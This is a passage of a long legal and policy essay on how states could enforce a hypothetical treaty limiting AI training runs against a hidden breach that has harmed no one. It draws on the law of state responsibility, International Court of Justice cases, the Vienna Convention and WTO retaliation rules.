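# Enforcing International AI Agreements Against Secret Violations When No Harm Can Be Shown

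## A hidden breach that has hurt no one yet

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about how they and the companies on their territory will build and use AI systems. The most ambitious proposals would limit how large a model anyone may train. Enforcement is what the other parties may do when a government breaks such a promise, from diplomatic protest through sanctions to, on some accounts, sabotage or force. In trade disputes, the complaining state can usually point to a loss, such as the sales it missed because of a tariff, which economists can estimate. A limit on AI training succeeds only if it works before any loss occurs. This leaves open what a state may do when another government has hidden a violation that has not hurt anyone.

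Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to declare every AI training run above 10^22 FLOP and to conduct none above 10^24 FLOP. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data, and its size is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the arithmetic steps it takes. A company in state B then trains a model above the upper limit at a site that B never declared. State A learns of the run from its intelligence services, but the model has not harmed anyone.

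The two numbers come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. In the middle band, the draft requires approval and monitoring, while the example requires only a declaration. Below 10^22 FLOP, the draft requires neither approval nor monitoring, though it prohibits some kinds of AI research whatever the size of the run. The example's requirement is closer to a case discussed in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, in which the United States and China declare large runs in advance and continue developing AI.

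By current standards, 10^24 FLOP is not much. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A thousand of them running at half that speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, and would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote. Their draft forbids clusters of more than sixteen such chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen would need about four years to reach the upper limit, but only two weeks to reach the lower one. So B's company needed a large cluster, but one that a medium-sized firm could easily afford.

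### Why A may have no harm to show

Suppose the run was the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which is four times the limit. A will still struggle to name a victim. Anyone has been able to download DeepSeek-R1 since January 2025, and B can fairly ask what damage a run of that size has ever done. A can reply that the size of the run is a poor guide to what the new model can do. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of the same size two years later can produce a model that would once have needed about nine times as much computation. This is a good reply, but it establishes only a risk. The model might be dangerous, or it might be a slightly better chatbot, and A probably cannot find out which without access to it.

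The company may also never release the model, in which case it has no outside users and nobody outside could have been harmed by it. Powerful unreleased models are already a real concern. According to a note published with *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, are reportedly worried about internal models becoming too powerful to launch safely. An unreleased model can still matter a good deal. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about systems that could automate AI research, because they might find more efficient algorithms, which would make any limit on computation less effective. That would damage the agreement without causing a loss that anyone could claim for.

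Scher and colleagues argue that an AI system that escaped human control would threaten everyone, wherever it was. If a company in B built one, A would therefore be about as exposed as every other country, including those that never signed the agreement. A court or tribunal used to asking what a particular claimant lost would find A's answer unusually general.

The timing of harm makes this problem worse. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because controls would afterwards have to cover a model's use as well as its development. The outcome they fear most, the permanent loss of human control, would prove harm conclusively, but too late for the proof to be useful. Even if their forecasts are far too gloomy, a government that waits for damage before responding to a breach will either find none, because the limit was unnecessary,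 or find it too late for a sensible response.

A can point to some losses from keeping its side of the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would forgo useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. But A agreed to bear those losses, and would have borne them even if B had complied. The loss caused by the breach itself is harder to put a figure on. The War on the Rocks article describes the benefit of a declaration agreement as warning, meaning less chance of a strategic surprise and of an expensive scramble to catch up, and A has lost that warning. If A now spends ten billion dollars on an emergency programme, it can cite that figure as its loss, but B will answer that A chose to spend the money.

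### Hidden and open violations

A covert violation is one the state hides, while an overt one happens in plain view, as when a government announces that it no longer accepts the limit and starts building. Scher and colleagues distinguish the two because the remedies differ. Chip tracking, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers can uncover a secret run, but they do not stop a government that does not mind being seen. Against open defiance, the draft relies on export controls and on pressure that begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and may escalate to disrupting the project.

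An open violation is in one respect easier for A to handle, because nobody disputes the facts and the other parties can decide together whether to renegotiate, retaliate or leave. A hidden run is worse for A, because B keeps benefiting from A's compliance while not complying itself, and A can prove the breach only by exposing some of what its intelligence services can see. The secrecy suggests that somebody knew about the limit, but not who. B's government may have ordered the run, tolerated it, or known nothing about it, and A's first approach to B will probably have to allow for all three possibilities. Scher and colleagues also expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and racing for superintelligence themselves. Too harsh a response can therefore start the race that the limit was meant to prevent.

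### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about cases like this tend to go wrong by confusing four questions: whether B committed a breach, who may complain of it, what the complainant may do in response, and how far that response may go.

A state breaches an international obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that completed the standard articles on state responsibility in 2001, left damage out of this definition, although a particular treaty can require it. The example contains two breaches. B failed to declare the run, which would have violated a procedural duty even if the run had stayed below the upper limit, and the run exceeded that limit. Because a company did the training, and governments are not automatically responsible for everything a firm does on their soil, A must also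 show that B's authorities directed the run or that the agreement obliged B to prevent it. Good drafting avoids most of this problem. In the War on the Rocks case, national law binds the laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters, and they must keep tamper-evident records.

Who may complain depends on what "injury" means. In the law of state responsibility, injury is any material or moral damage that a wrongful act causes. In trade remedy law, it is measurable harm to a domestic industry, for example in prices and lay-offs. Lawyers also call a state "injured" when it is entitled to invoke a breach in its own right, even if it has suffered no material damage. If a treaty has only two parties, A is clearly the one to complain, but if it has a hundred, it matters a great deal whether all of them may.

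The law distinguishes two kinds of peaceful response open to A. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that is lawful in any case, such as cancelling a summit or ending the voluntary sharing of safety research. A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful, but that the law permits in order to make a wrongdoing state comply. For example, if the agreement required A to give B access to its data centres, A might shut B's inspectors out until B opened the hidden site. Newspapers use the word more loosely. When China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls in November 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the term meant retaliation in general. A countermeasure in the legal sense requires a prior breach by B, and if A is wrong about the breach, its own act is unlawful.

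The absence of harm causes the most trouble in deciding how large A's response may be and how long it may last, because a response has to be in proportion to something. A spokesman for B who says that B has nothing to answer for because nobody was hurt is using a fact about the proper size of the response to deny the breach. An official in A who says that A may do as it pleases because B cheated is making the opposite mistake, using the breach to ignore the limits on the response.

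### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty in force limits training runs. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on computation. The European Union's AI Act, from the same year, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the Act is EU legislation rather than a treaty, and crossing the threshold gives developers extra duties without prohibiting the training run.

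The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have so far agreed only to talk. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. The channel's purpose is also unclear. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the two sides have no shared definition of an incident, whereas in 1963 Washington and Moscow both understood what a nuclear incident looked like. Without a shared definition, an undeclared training run might or might not count as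 an incident.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. A government that suspected the other of ignoring the understanding would have no agreed text to cite. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, recorded that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulation. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

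Other governments have been more willing to sign statements on AI, but none of these are binding. In September, 22 leaders launched a call for control of frontier AI models. One of its suggestions is that the UN consider a body able to verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Tribune. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, but the United States and China again did not. The Next Web reported that month that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

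As of the latest news, the agreement between A and B is still hypothetical, and anyone drafting a real one could still choose how to enforce it. On 3 December, American officials and six companies set dates for internal controls and outside audits under a US accord, but that is a domestic arrangement between a government and firms (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Trager sees little hope at present that Washington and Beijing will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026, the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs).

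### Five views of what A may do

One view is that A may respond simply because B broke its word, without showing any loss. A stricter rule, suggested by trade law, would let A take back only as much as it has measurably lost. Others would have A bring its evidence to a treaty body and act on that body's finding. A treaty could also settle the matter beforehand by listing the significant breaches and attaching a consequence to each. Some hold that a threatened state must protect itself when the danger is grave enough, whatever the treaty provides.

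## The view that breach alone is enough

On the first of these views, A has to prove only that B broke its promise. General international law already comes close to this position in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Governments have never turned the 59 articles into a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. The articles leave the content of states' promises to other texts and set out what follows when a state breaks one. Roberto Ago, who gave the project its structure, insisted on separating what states promise from what follows when they break a promise, and the question of harm depends on that separation.

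### Where harm comes in

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. Damage is not necessary unless the particular obligation requires it. In paragraph 9 of its commentary, the International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty under which each party must enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact the law has broken the treaty, and the others need not point to any loss.

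A therefore has to start with the wording of the agreement. Some obligations forbid causing harm, so there is no breach until harm occurs. Others demand precautions, and a state that neglects them is in breach even if no harm results. A limit on training runs is simpler than either, because it flatly prohibits a specified act. In its commentary on Article 31, the Commission discusses similar breaches, such as fishing in a closed season, emitting more than a prescribed amount, and taking too much water from a river. The damage in such cases may be distant or uncertain, but a breach can be established without measuring it. States accept these unconditional limits because they expect to gain from them in the long run.

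The same reasoning works against A if the treaty is worded differently. States can agree on special rules, and a clause against training any model "that endangers another party" would make danger part of the breach. A would then have to prove that a model it has never examined is dangerous. Scher and colleagues avoid this by setting numerical limits. Their draft also provides that any unauthorised run above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so B cannot defend itself by saying it wanted a better translation tool. Under the general law, B's purpose would not affect whether it had breached the treaty anyway, unless the treaty said otherwise. The presumption matters more for the draft's clauses on sabotage and force, which depend on what a state is trying to build.

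One objection to a rule like this is that it catches trivial breaches. A run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the limit, as does one a hundred times larger. Under the Commission's scheme, both are breaches, but the form and amount of reparation a state owes depend partly on the actual damage.

### When a company does the training

B will probably answer that a company carried out the run. If a government laboratory had done it, the run would count as B's own act, because the organs of a state act for the state. Under Article 8, a private firm's run counts as B's act only if the firm carried out that specific run on B's instructions or under B's direction or control.

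The International Court of Justice set a high bar for attributing a rebel group's acts to a state in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed and supported the contra rebels, who depended on it heavily. The Court still declined to treat their abuses as American acts without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal later preferred a looser test of overall control, although the International Law Commission pointed out that the chamber was deciding a different kind of question. Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's acts either. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that the government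 used its ownership to direct the seizure.

By these standards, subsidies, cheap electricity and even a controlling shareholding would not be enough for A to attribute the company's training run to B. A would need evidence of something like an instruction, which satellite images of a warm warehouse do not provide. B could still become responsible afterwards under Article 11, which covers private conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. B might do this by moving the model into a national programme and defending the way the company trained it.

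A can more easily complain about what B itself failed to do. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania had apparently not laid the mines, but it knew or must have known about them and gave no warning. When militant students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was responsible from the start for failing to protect it, although the students were not yet acting for the state. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court similarly said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction.

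To use this argument, A needs an obligation that covers private conduct, and small differences in wording matter. In Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Article IV adds a duty not to permit any entity within the party's jurisdiction to exceed the training limits. A party can satisfy a duty to prohibit by passing a law and enforcing it. "Permit" suggests that the government knew of the violation, or at least avoided finding out. Lawyers usually read a duty to prevent as a duty to take all reasonable measures, rather than as a guarantee. B could then reply that it licensed large data centres, inspected them regularly, and was deceived.

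It is easier to hold B responsible for the missing declaration than for the other breach, because the draft requires each party to report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, including runs by private entities, and makes no exception for runs the government had not heard about. A party that discovers a run above the limits must also report it and halt it if it is still going, and B cannot plead ignorance of the run for long once A has told it where to look.

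### Who may complain

In a two-party agreement, B owed the duty to A individually, so A may complain. If a hundred states have joined, Article 42 treats A as an injured state in two situations. One is when the breach affects A distinctly from the other parties, as pollution of the high seas affects the states whose beaches it reaches. A hidden model that has done nothing rarely affects one party distinctly from the others, although A could argue that this one does because A is B's only close competitor.

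The other situation is the breach of an interdependent obligation, which each party performs on condition that the others do. Such a breach injures every other party if it radically changes their position regarding further performance. The International Law Commission gives disarmament and nuclear-free-zone treaties as examples, and adds that all the parties may be equally affected even though none has suffered quantifiable damage. For instance, if one party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed sovereignty over an unclaimed part of the continent, all the others could demand that it annul the claim.

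A limit on training looks much like disarmament in this respect. Scher and colleagues argue that if only the cautious stop, everyone else will carry on towards superintelligence, so a government has little reason to hold back unless its rivals do too. But the Commission wanted the category to be narrow and warned that not every breach of such a treaty will qualify. B can argue that one run at four times the limit leaves every party in roughly the same position as before. A would find it even harder to argue that a missing declaration for a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP radically changed anything. A's case improves if it finds a second site, or evidence that the first run was practice for a larger one.

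Article 48 covers parties that do not qualify as injured. Any party may invoke B's responsibility if the obligation is owed to all parties and protects their collective interest (an obligation *erga omnes partes*). That party can demand that B stop and give assurances. It can also seek reparation, but only for the benefit of an injured state or of those whom the obligation protects, and the Commission admitted that this right to seek reparation for others went somewhat beyond existing law. Whether a party is "injured" therefore still matters for claiming reparation for itself and for taking countermeasures.

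Both kinds of complainant must notify B of the claim, and both can lose it by waiver or by conduct that amounts to letting it lapse. These rules are hard to reconcile with keeping quiet to protect an intelligence source. Delay alone does not end the claim, since international law sets no fixed time limit, but A should avoid anything that looks like acceptance. A state does not need standing to make an ordinary diplomatic protest.

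### How the Court came to accept complaints without loss

The idea that a state may sue without having suffered a loss itself is older than the articles. In 1923 Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor, for refusing the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration. France, whose national had borne the loss, received damages.

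In 1966 the present Court came close to ruling out claims by states that had not been harmed themselves. Ethiopia and Liberia had asked it to declare that South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, violated the mandate under which South Africa governed the territory. Apartheid was at the centre of the case, but neither applicant had suffered from it directly. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender, used his casting vote to defeat the claim. The majority held that the applicants had no legal right or interest of their own in its subject matter. It refused to recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. It did not rule out legal interests without a material stake, but it held that some text or rule must clearly give such an interest to the state claiming it.

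Philip Jessup, the American judge, called the 1966 judgment "completely unfounded in law". In his dissent he accepted that international law had no general *actio popularis*, but argued that particular treaties had given states a right of action without having to show individual harm. The International Law Commission later described Article 48 as a deliberate departure from the 1966 decision. An AI agreement may be able to avoid the dispute with one clause entitling every party to complain of any breach, which ought to satisfy even the 1966 majority.

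Four years later, in *Barcelona Traction*, the Court changed direction, though it did not need to do so to decide the case. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, and lost because the company's own state was the proper claimant. The Court said that some duties are owed to a particular state and others to the international community as a whole, and that all states have a legal interest in protecting the second kind. Its examples of the second kind were the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. No court has added limits on AI training to that list, so A has to rely on the treaty and on being a party to it.

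*Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) is the judgment that helps A most. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, was living in Senegal, which had neither prosecuted him for torture nor extradited him. Belgium argued that it had a special interest because some of the complainants were Belgian nationals. The Court did not need to decide this, because it held that every party to the Convention against Torture may demand compliance with the duties in question. It reasoned that if a special interest were necessary, in many cases nobody could complain. A secret training run is very close to such a case. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, arguing that having an interest in other parties' compliance is different from having a right to sue them. The convention also allowed parties to opt out of the Court's jurisdiction, which is odd if every party was meant to be able to enforce it there.

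The Court went further in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), a case about the treatment of the Rohingya under the Genocide Convention. The Gambia, in West Africa, had suffered no injury. Bangladesh had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees but had made a reservation to the convention's clause on the Court's jurisdiction. The Court held by fifteen votes to one, with Xue again dissenting, that The Gambia could proceed.

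Myanmar had also argued that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which cannot be a party before the Court. The Court replied that The Gambia's motives for suing had no bearing on jurisdiction. That answers the legal objection, but broad standing may still invite politicised suits. Under an AI agreement, any of a hundred governments might sue a rival to embarrass it or to extract information about its data centres. Governments that fear this may refuse to join, or may join and reject the court clause. I take this worry seriously for an agreement about secret and commercially valuable facilities. But if only states that had suffered a loss could complain, most hidden runs would have no complainant. Drafters can deal with abuse more directly, for example by requiring consultation first and protecting confidential evidence.

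The climate opinion of 2025 supports A in two ways. The Court said that responsibility as such does not require damage, and that causation matters when a court determines reparation. It also treated states' duties under the main climate treaties as owed to all parties. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody disputes that greenhouse gases collectively cause harm, whereas B denies that its model causes any. The opinion is also advisory and so not binding, though states will find it hard to argue against it before the same judges.

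Standing gives A the right to make a claim, but a court also needs jurisdiction to hear it. When Portugal sued Australia over East Timor, the Court agreed in 1995 that self-determination is a right that concerns all states, but declined to decide the case because that would have required judging Indonesia, which had not consented. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally. Unless their agreement contained a court clause, each could have a valid claim against the other that no court could hear. The dispute article drafted by Scher and colleagues sends complaints to a council on which both countries would sit.

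### What A may demand with no loss to show

Article 30 obliges B to stop any breach that is still continuing, and proportionality does not limit this duty. But the duty does not help A if the breach ends before A recognizes it. Suppose that the run lasted 23 days and A's intelligence services need three months to understand what they have seen. Under Article 14, a breach is complete when the act is complete, even if its effects last. On that reading, the finished model is an effect of the breach, just as a victim's suffering is a lasting effect of torture, and there is no longer a run to stop.

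B's failure to declare the run, by contrast, arguably continues until B declares it, so A can insist on a full declaration now. A can also object to each new step B takes with the hidden model. Scher and colleagues set a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model), so an attempt to improve the hidden model that exceeded this ceiling would be a new breach.

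A may also ask for assurances and guarantees that B will not do it again, if the circumstances require them. An assurance is normally a statement, while a guarantee involves preventive measures. In the *LaGrand* case of 2001, the United States had failed to inform two arrested Germans of their right to consular help. The Court held that an American commitment to implement specific measures met Germany's request for a general assurance. B might likewise offer to meter the electricity of large data centres or to make cloud companies keep records. This could be more useful to A than an apology, since A mainly fears the next run.

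Satisfaction is the remedy for an affront that cannot be valued in money. The leading example is the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990. French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, and France later agreed with New Zealand to confine two of them for three years on the Pacific island of Hao. Both left early and France did not send them back. The two governments came to agree during the arbitration that an affront to a state's honour, dignity or prestige is enough for reparation, although one argument at the start had been that reparation required damage. The tribunal found that France had caused New Zealand non-material damage "of a moral, political and legal nature".

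New Zealand obtained a modest remedy. The tribunal declared publicly that France had broken its obligations, awarded no compensation, and recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund for friendly relations between the two peoples. It refused to order the agents back to Hao because the three years for which France had to keep them there had expired. A would be better placed on this last point, since the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date. A could ask B for an acknowledgement, an inquiry into how the run went unnoticed, and the prosecution of those responsible, but not for anything humiliating or out of proportion to the injury.

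Compensation is unavailable for a simpler reason. Article 36 covers only damage that has a monetary value, and A has none. The International Law Commission says compensation is not meant to punish, so a tribunal could not fine B for its secrecy. A's best attempt would be to claim what it spent on responding. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the debris, and the Soviet Union eventually paid Can$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting liability. But in that case radioactive debris had landed on Canadian soil. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the Law of the Sea tribunal refused to reimburse Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for the time its officials had spent dealing with the unlawful arrest of a ship, because this was part of their normal work. B would argue that A's intelligence analysts were also doing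 their normal work.

### Deleting the model

That leaves restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. For a run above the limit, B would have to make the company delete the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Article 35 excuses B only if restitution is materially impossible, or if its burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of having restitution instead of compensation. The company's objection that it spent millions on the model is weak, because A cannot get compensation instead, and because the International Law Commission prefers the injured state's position in doubtful cases.

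But restitution should not give A more than it would have had if B had complied. Suppose B's company had stayed below 10^24 FLOP and B had only failed to declare the run. If B had declared it, the example agreement would have allowed the company to train and keep the model. A could therefore demand a late declaration with supporting records, but not the model's deletion.

Even where A is entitled to deletion, it will struggle to verify it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights occupy about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch technicians wipe the servers at the hidden site, but they cannot prove that nobody made a copy beforehand. Access logs would help if the company kept them and did not alter them. Interviews with engineers or rewards for whistleblowers might also help. These measures make cheating riskier for B,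 but they do not establish that no copy remains.

Hardware is easier to check, and the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on it heavily. Inspectors supervise and certify the destruction of chips, and after a violation the council may require a party to give up AI hardware. Taking away a large cluster would prevent another training run of the same size, but it would do less about a model that already exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is more than enough to hold a surviving copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

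If the company has already published the weights, deletion is materially impossible. Scher and colleagues concede that probably no one could stop people from using models that developers released before the agreement. Even where deletion is possible, the engineers would keep whatever they had learned from the run.

The drafters could improve A's position by forbidding any party to keep or use a model trained in an unlawful run. Possession would then be a continuing breach, and A could demand deletion as cessation, which is not subject to the limit on disproportionate burdens. The clause would not help anyone find a hidden copy, but whoever found one later would have proof of a continuing breach.

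### Suspending the agreement

If B breaches the treaty, A may no longer want to be bound by it. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers this situation, separately from the law of state responsibility. Any breach makes B responsible, but only a material breach allows A to suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if it amounts to repudiation or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

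The wording favours A because it requires the violated provision to be essential but does not expressly require the violation to be grave. The upper limit on training is clearly essential to an agreement whose purpose is to limit training. The duty to declare is arguably essential too, since the parties cannot check anything without declarations, though B would say that one missing form is a poor reason to end a treaty.

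If A and B are the only parties, a material breach by B entitles A to suspend or terminate the agreement. If there are more than two parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement. Acting alone, A may suspend the treaty between itself and B if the breach specially affects A. If the treaty is interdependent and the breach radically changes every party's position, A may suspend its obligations towards all of them. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, A must normally notify the other parties first and, except in cases of special urgency, give them three months to object.

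A state can lose its case by ending a treaty before the other side has broken it. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part of the work, Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river, and in May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty at an end. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the declaration was premature, because building the alternative had not broken the treaty and the breach came only when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube in October 1992.

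A would run the same risk if the agreement limited only training runs and A reacted while B's company was still installing the chips. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making the hidden cluster itself a breach. Each party must move its larger clusters into declared facilities within 120 days, update its register of them at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

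Suspension also has drawbacks for A. If A suspended the whole agreement, it could train whatever it liked, but B would be equally free in its dealings with A, and A would lose its inspection rights just when it most wanted them. The International Law Commission observes that suspension may be of little value to an injured state that mainly wants the other side to comply. Ordinary withdrawal would be worse for A under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its own large clusters. Article 60 also allows A to suspend only part of the treaty, so A could stop reporting its own medium-sized runs while still observing the upper limit.

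## The view that responses should match measured harm

If A may suspend a treaty over one hidden run, B will want a limit on A's response. The best-known limit of this kind comes from trade law. A government that wins a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) may retaliate if the loser does not comply, but normally only up to the value of what it is losing.

### A fair price for breaking a promise

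The American law professors Schwartz and Sykes (2002) give the best defence of the rule in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*. They treat trade agreements as contracts between politicians, who want political support rather than money, and ask what these politicians would choose when keeping a promise would lose them too much support.

Suppose that keeping a promise would lose B 100 units of political support and is worth 60 units to A. If B breaks the promise and compensates A for the 60, A is no worse off and B is 40 better off. Economists call this an efficient breach. A penalty of 150 would prevent the breach and lose that gain. A penalty of 30 would be too low, because B would then break promises even when keeping them would help A more than it would hurt B. The penalty should therefore equal the harm. Lawyers call this a liability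 rule. Under the alternative, a property rule, B needs A's permission to break the promise, and the punishment for acting without it is so heavy that B would never do so.

Schwartz and Sykes, writing when the WTO had 144 members, think trade negotiators preferred the liability rule because a government that needed the consent of dozens of others would face demands from each. An AI agreement with a hundred parties could have the same problem. If B wanted to train a vaccine-design model at twice the limit, any one of the other 99 could refuse until B paid for its consent. Under a liability rule, B would announce the run, carry it out and compensate the others.

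The rule also restrains the complainant. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the WTO builds, the accused government could block sanctions because they required consensus. Members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to retaliate against American dairy quotas, and the Dutch never did. The United States increasingly relied on its own statute, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which after amendments in 1988 could require it to retaliate before a GATT panel had finished its work. According to Schwartz and Sykes, the WTO's founders introduced arbitration over the size of sanctions mainly to reduce penalties. Other governments could tell whether a panel had found a breach, but not easily whether the American response was excessive. Judging this would be even harder if A were responding to a model that only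 its intelligence services knew about.

Retaliation can also benefit the country that retaliates. A government that blocks imports helps its own producers, who may reward it politically. If A shut B's AI products out of its market, A's AI companies would gain, so A might be tempted to exaggerate a minor breach. Exaggerating is harder if A has to prove its loss to an outsider.

John Jackson, a leading scholar of trade law, argued that a member that loses a case must comply and has no right to compensate the other side and continue the violation. Schwartz and Sykes concede that the text gives him reasonable support. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, compensation and retaliation are temporary, and full compliance is preferred to either. In practice, though, a member can refuse to comply for as long as it is willing to bear the retaliation.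 The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef for years while the United States imposed extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year.

### Where trade law asks for injury

People who say that trade law requires injury are often thinking of trade remedies, the extra barriers a government puts up against particular imports. It may impose anti-dumping duties when foreign firms sell below the normal price, and countervailing duties when a foreign government has subsidised the goods. In both cases its investigators must show that the imports are causing material injury to a domestic industry or imminently threaten to. Safeguards are temporary barriers against a surge of imports, which may be fairly traded, and they require a higher standard of serious injury.

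These tests are a poor guide to what A should have to prove, because in the example B broke a promise. WTO law does not forbid companies to dump their goods, and a safeguards case does not require anyone to have done anything wrong. The importing government uses the injury to justify departing from its own tariff promises.

The rule for disputes between members is much more favorable to A. Under Article 3.8 of the WTO Understanding, a breach counts as a *prima facie* case of nullification or impairment, meaning the loss of a benefit that another member was entitled to expect. The accused member has to rebut the presumption. The United States tried to do so in the 1987 *Superfund* case, under the GATT. It taxed imported petroleum at 11.7 cents a barrel and domestic petroleum at 8.2 cents, and argued that the 3.5-cent difference had hardly affected trade. The panel answered that the rule protected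 the conditions of competition, so the volume of trade was irrelevant. It added that no government had ever rebutted the presumption.

A decade later the WTO's Appellate Body, its standing court of appeal, took the same approach in *Bananas III*. The United States had joined four Latin American countries in challenging the European Union's import regime, although it grew few bananas and exported almost none to Europe. The Appellate Body let the American complaint proceed, partly because the United States might export bananas one day. Davies, in *The DSU Article 3.8 Presumption*, argues that the prevailing reading of the presumption departs from its plain words, and that this reading may have encouraged accused governments to argue about trade effects even though the rules protect competitive opportunities. Still, complainants have won without having suffered damage.

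A member harmed without a breach has much less recourse. Under Article 26, a government may complain that a lawful measure has deprived it of an expected benefit, but it must justify the complaint in detail, and the other government need not withdraw the measure. A would be in roughly this position if B's company had used a better algorithm to build an equally powerful model while staying just below the training limit.

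The harm limit applies at the retaliation stage, where Article 22.4 requires the level of retaliation to be equivalent to the level of nullification or impairment. A member may not decide for itself that another has broken the rules, and may not retaliate without authorisation. The winner of a dispute can ask to retaliate only after the loser has had a reasonable period to comply. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it. They count only the continuing loss after the deadline, so a violator faces no retaliation for losses before it.

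### Bananas, and a law that frightened exporters

The first arbitration under this rule came out of the banana dispute. The United States asked in 1999 to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. They compared what American companies were earning with an estimate of what they would have earned under a lawful import regime. Most of the loss fell on firms that distributed Latin American bananas. The arbitrators refused to count lost American sales to Latin America, such as fertiliser for the plantations, because the European Union's obligations did not protect trade between the United States and third countries.

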